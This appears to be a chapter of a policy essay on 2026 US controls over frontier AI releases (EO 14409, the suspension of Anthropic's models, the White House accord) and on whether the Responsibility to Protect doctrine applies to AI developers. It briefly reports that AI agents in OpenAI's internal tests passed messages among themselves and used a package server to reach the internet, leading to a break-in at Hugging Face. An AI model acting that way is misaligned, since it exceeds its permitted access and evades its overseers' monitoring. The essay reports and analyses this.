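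President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told national security agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

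- ask whether an unreleased model was covered
- give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help the government choose those partners, who would get the model early

An earlier draft of the executive order allowed an access period of up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the order gives no reason for the access period, though press reports suggested that officials wanted time to find and fix vulnerabilities. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

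Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. It forbade access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, by any foreign national, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It also said that the letter gave no specific details of the danger, but that it understood the government was worried about a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter, but the claim that it lacked details comes only from Anthropic.

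On June 26 the government let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. The controls ended on June 30, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day with new filters against harmful hacking requests. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releasing future models.

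OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said publicly that the government had requested this. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked the government picking the customers. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

On the same day, agents in OpenAI's internal tests, some of them running GPT-5.6 Sol, began leaving one another the messages that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The government had spent two weeks limiting who outside OpenAI could use the new model, but the copies that helped cause the harm were running inside the company.

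The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

### Why critics call this licensing

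Under the definition used earlier, an activity needs a licence if it is unlawful until an official approves it. The controls on Anthropic met that definition for access by foreigners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick wrote in a June 30 letter that exporting the models no longer required a licence, and said on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His list of what Anthropic had agreed to also reads much like a list of licence conditions.

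GPT-5.6 is a different case because no published law or order made its release unlawful, and OpenAI agreed to a request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, argues that OpenAI certainly "took note" of what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before and was not really free to refuse. This is a plausible inference about OpenAI's motives, but the company might also have agreed because it shared the government's concern or wanted to keep a large customer happy.

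Other critics reached the same conclusion from different political starting points. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its writer predicted, when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would become compulsory. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains how this could happen without any threat. The benchmark is secret, so a developer has to take part to find out whether its model is covered. The government also helps to choose the partners who get early access, and a company that stays away gives up its influence over that choice. Reddy considers whether developers might ignore the framework instead, but thinks this unlikely after June.

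The best evidence of coercion is a later statement by Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's AI task force. According to the Cato Institute, he has said that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". Cato describes this as possible jawboning, which means threatening official action to get a company to do something the law does not require. The Supreme Court has restricted the practice when officials use it to suppress speech, most recently in *NRA v Vullo* (2024). A developer would still have to prove that officials had threatened it and that its release counted as speech.

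### The government's case

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to protect government systems and critical infrastructure while keeping American AI companies in the lead. Officials were also concerned that military intelligence services in China or Russia could misuse the models. Anthropic itself had considered Mythos dangerous enough to restrict, so the government was not alone in seeing a risk.

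Secrecy is reasonable up to a point. Publishing a way round a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a public list of test questions would let developers train their models to pass. The suspension also lasted only 18 days. Defenders regained access before everyone else, and it ended after Anthropic had added protections. At the invented rate used earlier, $200 million of benefits a month, the delay would cost about $120 million. That is not much if the delay prevented a serious attack, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it did.

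The Center for American Progress calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the June 2 order. That is a fair political criticism but a doubtful legal one. Section 3(c) only prevents officials from using that section as their authority for a licence, and section 5 expressly preserves the Commerce Department's powers under other laws. The Center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

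The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the procedure, including who decides, by what standard, how long a decision takes and where a company can appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests combining classified tests with a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether they face a review.

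Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blames a lack of preparation for what he called an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quotes. As a former official of the other party, he is not neutral, but the government has published nothing that could prove him wrong.

### Interfering more and dominating less

Suppose that 20 American companies each want to release one frontier model in a year. Under an informal system, officials block one model and give no reason. Under a published statute, an authority refuses three models because they fail stated tests, and the developers can appeal to a court. This invented example shows how a system can protect one kind of freedom better and the other worse. The statute interferes three times as often, but under the informal system all 20 developers depend on the goodwill of officials, including the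 19 who were not blocked.

A developer in that position has good reason to avoid offending the government, even on matters unrelated to safety. In 2026, the administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk", which, according to Reddy, followed the company's objections to the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that the export controls were a punishment for those objections, but the government gave no public reasons, so that possibility can't be ruled out. Another company might therefore keep quiet as a precaution.

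This also partly answers Carter and Kramer. Even if only actual or probable interference counts, counting blocked models understates it, because that leaves out everything developers do to avoid a block. Whether this uncounted interference outweighs two extra refusals depends on the numbers, so their view does not automatically favour the published rule.

A company given no published reasons can still bring constitutional claims, so Cato goes too far in claiming that it cannot go to court. Ordinary review is much harder, however, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on commercial export controls, exempts most decisions under it from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies. Order 14409 also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue on the order alone if officials kept a model for 60 days instead of 30.

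A published rule can still allow domination. A statute that let officials refuse any model "in the public interest" would leave developers guessing as before, and an appeal that takes two years would come too late for a model that will be out of date in one. The rule would need tests that a developer can apply to its own model in advance, written reasons, a deadline and a judge who can see classified evidence. Several bills in Congress would replace the informal approvals with a statutory process. Even Anthropic, the company with the most obvious grievance, said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

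### The White House accord

On September 29 the administration tried a less intrusive approach, a one-page accord that Trump signed with OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Each company promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

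1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord interferes very little with developers, because they can release a model without anyone's permission. It also covers training. If OpenAI had followed these steps properly in June, an auditor might have noticed that agents were using a package server to reach the internet.

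An outside auditor would check whether a company's controls operate as the company intended. The accord sets no pass mark for the model itself and does not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings. The company chooses the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that the researchers in Gujarat found among pollution auditors. If the auditor reports a serious failure, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop the release.

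Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

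The promises became more concrete on December 3, when officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They only "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* reports that they also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Coordination may spread good methods quickly, but it also lets the largest developers shape the standards for their own audits, which is the capture that critics fear a licence would cause.

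The accord protects developers less than its voluntary form suggests. It sets out what companies should do but does not limit the government, which can still use export controls and keeps its testing framework secret. A company could carry out all four steps and lose access to its market the next day without a public explanation. Third parties also cannot enforce the promise they receive under the accord.

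## Sovereignty as responsibility and the dispute over it

States also claim a right to non-interference. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids them to use force against one another, and Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of essentially domestic matters, except when the Security Council takes enforcement action. Newly independent former colonies valued these rules highly because they had few other defences against stronger states.

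Under the idea of sovereignty as responsibility, a state's claim to sovereignty depends on protecting its people. The dispute is mostly about who judges whether a state has failed to protect them, and what outsiders may then do.

### Deng and people displaced within their own countries

Francis Deng, an anthropologist and diplomat, comes from Abyei, an area that both Sudan and South Sudan claim. In 1992 the UN secretary-general appointed Deng as his representative on internally displaced persons, people who have fled their homes but not their country.

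A refugee who crosses a border can turn to a treaty and a UN agency. Someone displaced within their own country remains under a government that has failed to protect them and may have driven them from their home. That government can invoke its sovereignty to refuse entry to foreign aid organisations. It can also declare that the displaced are not its citizens. Mares (2024) points out in *Recovering African contestation and innovation in global politics* that Deng wrote of protecting all nationals, not all citizens, so that a government could not escape its responsibility by taking away people's citizenship.

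In *Sovereignty as Responsibility* (1996), a book about conflict in Africa, Deng and four co-authors argued that a government earns its authority by protecting people and providing for their basic welfare. It answers first to the people it governs and ultimately to the international community. If it cannot cope, it should ask for help, and if it refuses help while people die, it should expect others to act.

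The argument was useful in diplomacy. According to Mares, Deng began almost every meeting with a government by explaining his view of sovereignty, and only then raised the situation of the country's displaced people. This let officials accept foreign aid as a way of exercising their sovereignty rather than as an admission that they had lost it.

### The commission of 2001

Two events in the 1990s made the question more urgent. In 1994 the Security Council failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda, although UN troops were already there. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over its treatment of people in Kosovo, without the Council's permission. Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, asked governments how they would respond to another Rwanda if they considered intervention an unacceptable assault on sovereignty.

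Canada responded by setting up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, whose twelve members came from different parts of the world. Its report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), gave the doctrine its best-known form. The commissioners wanted governments to stop arguing about a "right to intervene", which drew attention to the intervening state, and to consider the people in danger first.

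*The Responsibility to Protect* gives the first responsibility for protecting people to the state concerned, because that state is best placed to understand and solve its own problems. Other states have a fallback responsibility if that state is clearly unwilling or unable to protect people or is itself attacking them, or if events inside it directly threaten people outside it.

The commissioners divided the work into three responsibilities. Outsiders should first help to prevent a crisis. If prevention fails, they should react, starting with measures such as sanctions and criminal prosecution. After a military intervention, they should help to rebuild, including by protecting people from revenge attacks and restoring courts, and then hand back control. The commissioners considered prevention the most important of the three. They cited an estimate that seven international interventions in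 the 1990s had cost about $200 billion and that better prevention could have saved $130 billion of this. The estimate depends on guesses about wars that never happened, but the savings would be large even if it were wrong by half.

Military action had to satisfy six criteria:

- **Right authority:** the Security Council should authorise it.
- **Just cause:** large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing is happening or about to happen.
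- **Right intention:** the main purpose is to stop the suffering.
- **Last resort:** there are good reasons to believe that milder measures would fail.
- **Proportional means:** the intervention uses no more force, for no longer, than protection requires.
- **Reasonable prospects:** it will probably succeed, and it will probably not do more harm than inaction.

Just cause covered deaths from neglect, state collapse and natural disasters that a government could not or would not deal with. It did not cover military coups, systematic racial discrimination or the jailing of political opponents, for which the commissioners recommended sanctions at most. They also rejected overthrowing a government as an aim, but accepted that outsiders might have to disable its capacity to harm its people. Disabling that capacity is hard to separate from overthrowing the government when the danger comes from its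 own army.

Somebody also has to establish the facts, and both sides in a conflict have reasons to distort them. Many people suggested the International Committee of the Red Cross as an impartial judge, but it refused because it can only work with the consent of all sides. The commissioners relied instead on reports by UN agencies and special fact-finding missions, and left the decision with the Security Council, whose members have their own interests.

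The commissioners proposed a partial remedy for deadlock in the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a resolution. They asked these members not to veto a protective intervention that had majority support unless their own vital interests were at stake. If the Council still failed to act, the General Assembly could take up the matter, or a regional organisation could intervene and seek the Council's approval afterwards.

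### What governments accepted in 2005

Governments never adopted the commission's report. At a UN summit in September 2005 they agreed on two paragraphs, 138 and 139, in a longer document. They adopted it by consensus, as Sulyok (2014), in *Interpretative Challenges in the 2005 World Summit Outcome*, notes. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* reproduces both paragraphs, which differ from the commission's proposals in several ways:

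| Question | Commission, 2001 | World Summit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm counts? | Large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing, including deaths from neglect or natural disaster | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
| When may outsiders use force? | The state is unwilling or unable to protect people, and the action meets all six criteria | Peaceful means are inadequate and the authorities are "manifestly failing" to protect people |
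| Who decides? | The Security Council first, with alternatives if it fails | The Security Council, case by case |
| What about the veto? | Permanent members should hold back | No mention |
| What happens afterwards? | Intervening states must help to rebuild | No specific duty after an intervention |

In May 2008 a cyclone killed tens of thousands of people in Myanmar, and the military government obstructed foreign aid. The French foreign minister suggested that the Responsibility to Protect might justify delivering the aid without permission. Other governments and UN officials objected that the narrower list of harms that leaders had agreed on in 2005 did not include natural disasters.

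The 2005 list is wider than the commission's in one respect, because it covers crimes against humanity. These can include persecution and mass imprisonment, which the commissioners had not accepted as grounds for war.

Paragraph 139 also uses weaker wording for force than for peaceful means. The international community "has the responsibility" to use diplomacy, humanitarian aid and other peaceful means, but governments wrote only that they "are prepared" to use force, which commits them to considering military action without promising to take it.

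Edward Luck, then the UN's special adviser on the doctrine, explains this in *Sovereignty, Choice, and the Responsibility to Protect* (2009) by distinguishing two kinds of sovereignty. Territorial sovereignty is a state's claim to keep outsiders out of its territory, and formerly colonised countries worried about it most. In April 2005 Egypt's ambassador, Maged Abdelaziz, warned that the doctrine would let "the strong judge the weak". Decision-making sovereignty is a state's freedom to choose its own policy, and powerful countries guarded it just as closely. Two weeks before the summit John Bolton, the American ambassador, wrote to other governments that neither the UN nor any individual state had a legal obligation to intervene.

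In the final text, countries afraid of invasion got a short list of crimes, an emphasis on help and prevention, and a requirement to go through the Security Council. Countries with large armies got a commitment to act only "case by case". Luck is right that this compromise made agreement possible, but it also meant that people facing a massacre could not count on anyone to come to their aid.

In a 2009 report the United Nations secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, reorganised the commitment into three pillars:

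1. Each state protects its own population from the four crimes.
2. Other states help it to do so, for example by training police or mediating in a dispute.
3. If it manifestly fails, other states respond promptly and decisively, by peaceful means or through the Security Council.

In a paper for the Stanley Center, Luck called the second pillar "too often neglected". The third pillar, which also covers peaceful measures, has received most of the attention.

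### Its legal status

The 2005 text is a General Assembly resolution, and such resolutions generally cannot bind states. The UN describes paragraphs 138 and 139 as a political commitment that rests on existing legal duties. A government that commits genocide breaks the Genocide Convention of 1948 and customary international law, but the Responsibility to Protect is not a further law that it breaks. Some courts enforce the human rights duty to protect, but no victim can sue over paragraph 138 alone.

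The two paragraphs also did not give states any new right to use force. A state that wants to use force in another country to protect people there still needs the Security Council's authorisation, unless that country's government consents or the force is lawful self-defence. Britain and a few other countries claim a separate right of humanitarian intervention in extreme cases, but most states reject it.

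In *Bosnia v Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice held that parties to the Genocide Convention have a legal duty to use all means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide, even abroad. It found that Serbia had broken this duty by not using its influence over the Bosnian Serb forces who killed about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. But the court added that states must stay within international law when they act to prevent genocide, so the duty does not authorise an invasion. The judgment covers only genocide, not war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity.

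The commissioners accepted in 2001 that state practice was too weak to have created a new rule of customary law. Many UN resolutions have since referred to the doctrine, but governments still disagree about what outsiders may or must do, so it is hard to argue that such a rule exists now.

### Libya, 2011

In February 2011 Libyan security forces fired on protesters, and an armed uprising began. The Security Council imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Muammar Gaddafi's family and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. On March 17, with Gaddafi's troops approaching the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation. Ten members, including South Africa, voted for the resolution. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

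French, British and American forces stopped the advance within days. NATO then took command and kept bombing for seven months, often in support of rebel offensives, until the rebels captured the country and killed Gaddafi. The African Union had proposed a ceasefire in April. Gaddafi said he accepted it, but the rebels refused any deal that left him in power.

NATO governments argued that civilians would not be safe while Gaddafi ruled. South Africa replied that NATO had used a mandate to protect people as a mandate to change the government. The intervention had the right authority and at first a plausible just cause, although a House of Commons committee concluded in 2016 that the British government had overstated the threat to civilians. Its later months are much harder to defend under the commission's criteria. *A Southern Conception of "Sovereignty as Responsibility"* (Quinton-Brown, 2022)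 quotes Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former senior official at the US State Department, admitting that the intervening states did not try to protect civilians on Gaddafi's side.

The intervening states also did little to rebuild Libya. The country fell into civil war, and fighting spread to Mali and other countries. The commissioners had warned ten years earlier that intervening states had too often left without a plan.

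### Syria, and Brazil's proposal

The Syrian government began shooting protesters in March 2011, the same month as the Libya resolution. In October Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that condemned the violence and mentioned possible sanctions. Russia's ambassador told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. More vetoes followed, and the UN human rights office later estimated that the war had killed more than 300,000 civilians in its first ten years.

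Russia's complaint about Libya had some basis, but it is a poor explanation for so many vetoes on Syria. Syria was an ally that hosted a Russian naval base, so Russia would have had reasons to protect its government anyway.

An invasion of Syria might also have failed the test of reasonable prospects, particularly after Russian forces joined the war in 2015. The stronger criticism concerns non-military measures. In May 2014 thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court, but Russia and China vetoed the referral. Two months later, however, the Council agreed to let aid convoys cross the border without the Syrian government's consent.

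Brazil had proposed a reform called "responsibility while protecting" in November 2011, under which states would have to exhaust peaceful means and weigh the likely consequences before using force. The Security Council would monitor how states carried out its mandate and hold them to it. In Libya, regular reviews would have forced NATO to explain its support for the rebels while it was still bombing.

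Western governments objected that requiring a fixed order of measures could lead to more deaths when a massacre was close, and Brazil later softened that requirement. Monitoring was a sound idea, but a permanent member taking part in an intervention could veto any attempt to end the mandate. An expiry date would help more, because the intervening states would need a new vote to continue. Governments never adopted Brazil's proposal, and it offered nothing directly to people in Syria, because the Council had not authorised any use of force there that could be monitored.

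### Responsible to whom?

Philip Cunliffe, a scholar of international relations, thinks the doctrine undermines the accountability it promises. As Mares quotes him, "For power to be truly responsible, it needs to be at least potentially accountable." A people can remove its own government, at least in principle. If that government must also satisfy an "international community", which nobody elects, it will start to answer to powerful states instead. Those states are bound only by their own idea of their responsibilities.

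The political theorist Adom Getachew similarly argues that the word "population" in the 2005 text describes people who only receive protection, whereas citizens take part in governing themselves.

Mares replies that both critics assume everyone agrees on who the people are. After independence, several governments decided that some of their inhabitants were foreigners left behind by colonial rule. Idi Amin expelled Uganda's South Asians on this ground, and Myanmar has denied citizenship to most of its Rohingya Muslims. A government that drives out a minority may be popular with everyone who remains. Accountability to "the people" therefore does not protect those the government excludes, which is a good reason for it to answer to someone outside the country as well.

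It does not address Cunliffe's complaint about the outsiders. Libyans could not vote NATO's leaders out of office, and no court regularly reviews the Security Council's decisions. The doctrine's supporters have explained why a government should be accountable to outsiders much better than they have explained how those outsiders should be accountable to the people they claim to protect.

### Pretexts and unequal sovereignty

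Russia claimed to be protecting people when it invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. Mares calls the 2008 claim cynical, and notes that no state can invoke the Responsibility to Protect by itself, because it is a UN doctrine that requires a UN decision. That defeats Russia's legal argument. Governments will still be able to borrow the doctrine's language, but they found humanitarian excuses for wars long before it appeared in 2001, so the doctrine did not create the problem.

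Selective use is a more serious objection. In November 2011, India complained in the Security Council that some countries spent heavily on changing a government in the name of protecting civilians, yet would not provide military helicopters for UN peacekeepers.

The commissioners had accepted part of this objection in advance. They wrote that the test of reasonable prospects would probably rule out military action against any permanent member of the Council, or any other major power, because it could start a much larger war. They argued that this was no reason to rule out intervention in other cases.

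The reply is a good defence of each rescue taken alone, but a weaker defence of the rule. If a weak state can lose its protection against invasion by abusing its people and a strong state cannot, the two are not equally sovereign. The commissioners pointed out that strong states still face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. But the permanent members can veto UN sanctions as well as force, and can use the veto to protect their allies, as happened with Syria. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after every veto, which makes a permanent member explain its vote but cannot overturn it.

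### Deng's argument about the postcolonial state

Many of the doctrine's supporters and critics say that Western governments developed it after Kosovo to justify armed intervention. Mares argues that this account leaves out where Deng's ideas came from. Deng had been writing about displaced people in southern Sudan since 1972. His father was a chief under British indirect rule, in which colonial officials governed through local leaders they considered traditional.

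In Deng's view, that system fixed people in separate ethnic groups and did little to prepare them to run a modern state. When Sudanese officials replaced British ones, southerners received only four of about 800 administrative posts, and all four were junior. The new rulers treated their own identity as the national one and regarded the south as a distortion left by colonialism. They invoked sovereignty to keep outsiders out of the wars that followed.

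Deng's remedy was mainly political. He wanted states to share power and resources fairly and to build institutions where groups could settle disputes without fighting, with help from neighbours and regional organisations. He was wary of punishing leaders if that would wreck a peace agreement, and he opposed democracies imposing new governments by force.

Mares's best example is Kenya, where violence after a disputed election in December 2007 killed more than a thousand people and displaced about 700,000. The government first called it an internal matter. Annan then led an African Union mediation that produced a power-sharing agreement, and later called the case a success for the Responsibility to Protect. The example is limited because the UN never voted to apply the doctrine, other researchers attribute much of the effort to outside powers' strategic interests, and both Kenyan sides eventually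 agreed to negotiate. It shows that the doctrine can work without soldiers when leaders, unlike Syria's, are willing to talk.

Quinton-Brown finds a similar view in the speeches of Asian, African and Latin American governments at the UN. He distinguishes qualified sovereignty, which has never included a right to commit genocide, from defeasible sovereignty, which a state can lose. Most of these governments accept the first and reject the second. They agree that the Security Council may authorise force to save civilians, but not that the intervening states may then decide who governs. The commissioners came closer to defeasible sovereignty when they wrote that, in practice, an intervention suspends claims to sovereignty while it lasts.

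Quinton-Brown also disputes that sovereignty prevented UN action in Rwanda in 1994. That April, Nigeria drafted a resolution on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, to give the UN force in Rwanda more troops and a mandate to protect civilians. The Security Council did not adopt it in time. The commissioners largely agreed with him on this point, since they blamed a failure of will.

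This history is good evidence that the doctrine is not a Western invention. By 2009 Abdelaziz, the Egyptian ambassador who had warned about the strong judging the weak, was reaffirming it on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, though he still worried about abuse. In 2021 the General Assembly voted 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to put the doctrine on its agenda every year.

The history does not prove that the doctrine excludes armed intervention. The African Union's founding treaty, which predates the 2001 report, gives the union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. African governments therefore accepted the use of force but wanted to control it themselves. The intervention in Libya also showed that an idea's origin does not determine how powerful states will use it later.

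In *When Sovereignty Fragments, Who Protects the People?*, written with Maiwen Ngalueth, Deng says he wanted to strengthen states. He says the Responsibility to Protect, which governments developed from his idea, put more emphasis on what outsiders do when states fail. He also raises a problem that neither version solves. In Abyei, three rival administrations claim authority and a UN force provides some security, so anyone asking whether the sovereign has failed must first decide which of the three is the sovereign.

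## Whether the argument carries over from states to AI developers

Deng's reasoning about governments began with power over other people's safety. Frontier developers also have this power, although they have no territory, army or seat at the UN. Their staff make decisions that put strangers at risk, as OpenAI's did in June 2026.

No one seems to have published the full argument that developers hold this power on the same terms as governments. An unsigned blog post, *Responsibility to Protect (R2P) in the digital age*, extends the doctrine to technology but addresses only states. The post recommends that countries with technical knowledge share it so that others depend less on foreign suppliers. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, which promotes the doctrine, discusses technology companies mainly in connection with atrocities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues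 that international law obliges states to regulate AI, which supports only part of the argument.

The following version is therefore a reconstruction, not anyone's published position:

1. Whoever holds power over other people's safety holds it on condition of protecting them.
2. Frontier developers hold such power over users and third parties.
3. A developer's freedom to deploy a model is therefore conditional on protecting them.
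4. If the developer fails, responsibility passes to the state.
5. If the state is unwilling or unable to act, responsibility passes to other states and international bodies.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth and fifth don't follow from the earlier steps alone. They also need the assumption that somebody must always protect the people at risk, and a reason for choosing each replacement. For example, if a babysitter walks out, her failure doesn't by itself oblige the neighbour to take over.

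### Power that comes with conditions

The first premise is too broad. A company that is the only maker of a heart drug has power over the safety of the patients who take it, yet most legal systems let the company stop production. A narrower premise is easier to defend, namely that people whose activities put others in serious danger may continue only while they take reasonable steps to protect them. We already apply this to drivers and surgeons, and it is enough to support the third step.

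The argument from state sovereignty does not settle what kind of law should govern AI developers. In *R2H and the Prospects For Peace* (2018), the legal philosopher David Luban distinguishes "conditional sovereignty", where a state starts with full control and conditions limit it, from "sovereignty as responsibility", where protecting people is part of what sovereignty means. Luban treats the two as equivalent for his purposes, but for AI they point to different laws. The first suits a power to stop deployment, because the developer starts out free to deploy, and the second suits a licence required before deployment.

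The narrower premise supports either law. Anyone who prefers a licence also has to argue that waiting for proof of danger would be too risky, or that the developer holds most of the evidence.

### How much power developers have

*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) distinguishes two ways of thinking about sovereignty. As an institution, sovereignty is a status that states grant one another and deny to everyone else. Large technology companies are richer than most states, but none can join the UN or sign a peace treaty. As a practice, sovereignty is the work that sovereigns do, and companies now do a good deal of it. For example, contractors fight in wars, and public authorities rely on private systems for surveillance.

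During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google shaped public health policy in several countries, although a government could still refuse their terms. *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence* (Roberts, 2024) describes how governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near an infected person. Apple and Google offered a tool that made such apps work properly on their phones, but designed it so that health authorities could not build central databases. Britain and Germany accepted those terms after struggling with their own designs, while France rejected them and built a separate app.

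Roberts distinguishes control from authority, which he defines as legitimate control. He finds that the largest technology companies have a great deal of control over AI but little public consent, and calls them "quasi-sovereigns". The companies' public consultations have been small and mostly unrepresentative, and have avoided questions about their core business. He doubts that the real benefits of their products make up for the missing consent.

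The second premise requires only control. A lack of authority strengthens the case for conditions, because a company cannot claim that the people at risk gave it this power. Developers' rules on weapons are an example. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) reports that Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, whose main task would be to stop a model from helping people make them. The company was right to want such a person, but strangers' lives may depend on rules that its employees write.

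Developers share this power with others. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) warns of "authority without consequence". He argues that the developer knows the model best, but not the laws, contracts and possible losses involved in each customer's work. He would let the hospital or bank that uses an AI agent decide whether the agent may take a particular action, while accepting strong controls on developers before they release the most capable models.

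This division is sensible for ordinary business use. A bank that lets an agent make payments should check those payments. But no customer took part in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so the second premise holds most clearly for internal use and for the decision to release a model.

### The East India Company's charter

An article on The Living Library compares today's largest technology companies with the East India Company, which by the mid-eighteenth century had its own army, territories and foreign policy. It says the East India Company's pursuit of profit sometimes led to millions of deaths, and that technology companies are close to becoming "corporate sovereigns" too. The comparison exaggerates the power of AI developers, who cannot tax or conscript anyone.

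Even while the East India Company governed much of India, it depended on a British charter. Parliament renewed the charter in 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853, changing the terms each time, and the Crown took over the company's territories in 1858. Britain could therefore impose conditions on a company far closer to a sovereign than OpenAI is, without having to argue that the company had forfeited its sovereignty.

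The charter did much less for people in India, who had no vote in Parliament. A conditional licence protects only the people its conditions cover, and a national authority may care less about third parties abroad.

### A company already answers to a state

A state that intervenes in another country has to justify acting there at all, whereas California does not need that justification to regulate a company in San Francisco. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes statutes that cover large AI developers as organisations, instead of particular models or uses. A legislature could pass such a statute under its ordinary power to regulate business.

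The law already attaches conditions to being a company. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that limited liability, which caps what shareholders can lose, is a privilege that the state grants. It says the privilege is justified only if insurance, regulation or compensation deals with the harm a company may do to others. This alone would not justify a licence for AI, since most bakeries have limited liability too. The argument is much stronger for companies that could do more harm than anyone could compensate.

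Developers do not generally claim to be sovereign either. OpenAI says in its blueprint for federal rules that representative government should decide how society manages frontier risks, "not private companies acting alone".

The best reply is that a state's legal supremacy can have little practical effect if the state depends on the companies it regulates. Srivastava and Bullock note that the European Union regulates American technology companies in the name of digital sovereignty and also works with them to build its "sovereign cloud". A government whose ministries run on one company's models may hesitate to suspend those models. Companies also sell independence as a product. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that this lets them define what AI sovereignty means.

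A government's dependence on AI developers explains why it might fail to act, but does not show that it lacks the right to. The remedy for dependence is to have other suppliers and enough expert staff. Srivastava and Bullock themselves expect companies to cooperate and compete with states, not replace them. The objection therefore defeats any claim that licensing needs a theory of forfeited sovereignty.

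It also exposes a mistake in the fourth step, which says that responsibility passes to the state only when a developer fails. A state with a duty to protect has that responsibility from the beginning, and the developer's failure passes on only the immediate job of stopping the danger. The original wording implies that a government that did nothing before the Hugging Face break-in had not yet failed anyone, but under the corrected wording it should already have been supervising the tests.

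### Developers have no population

Deng was concerned with people who had fled their homes but still lived under the government that had failed them. Most people who dislike a chatbot can cancel their subscription, and a developer's duties to them come mainly from contracts and consumer law.

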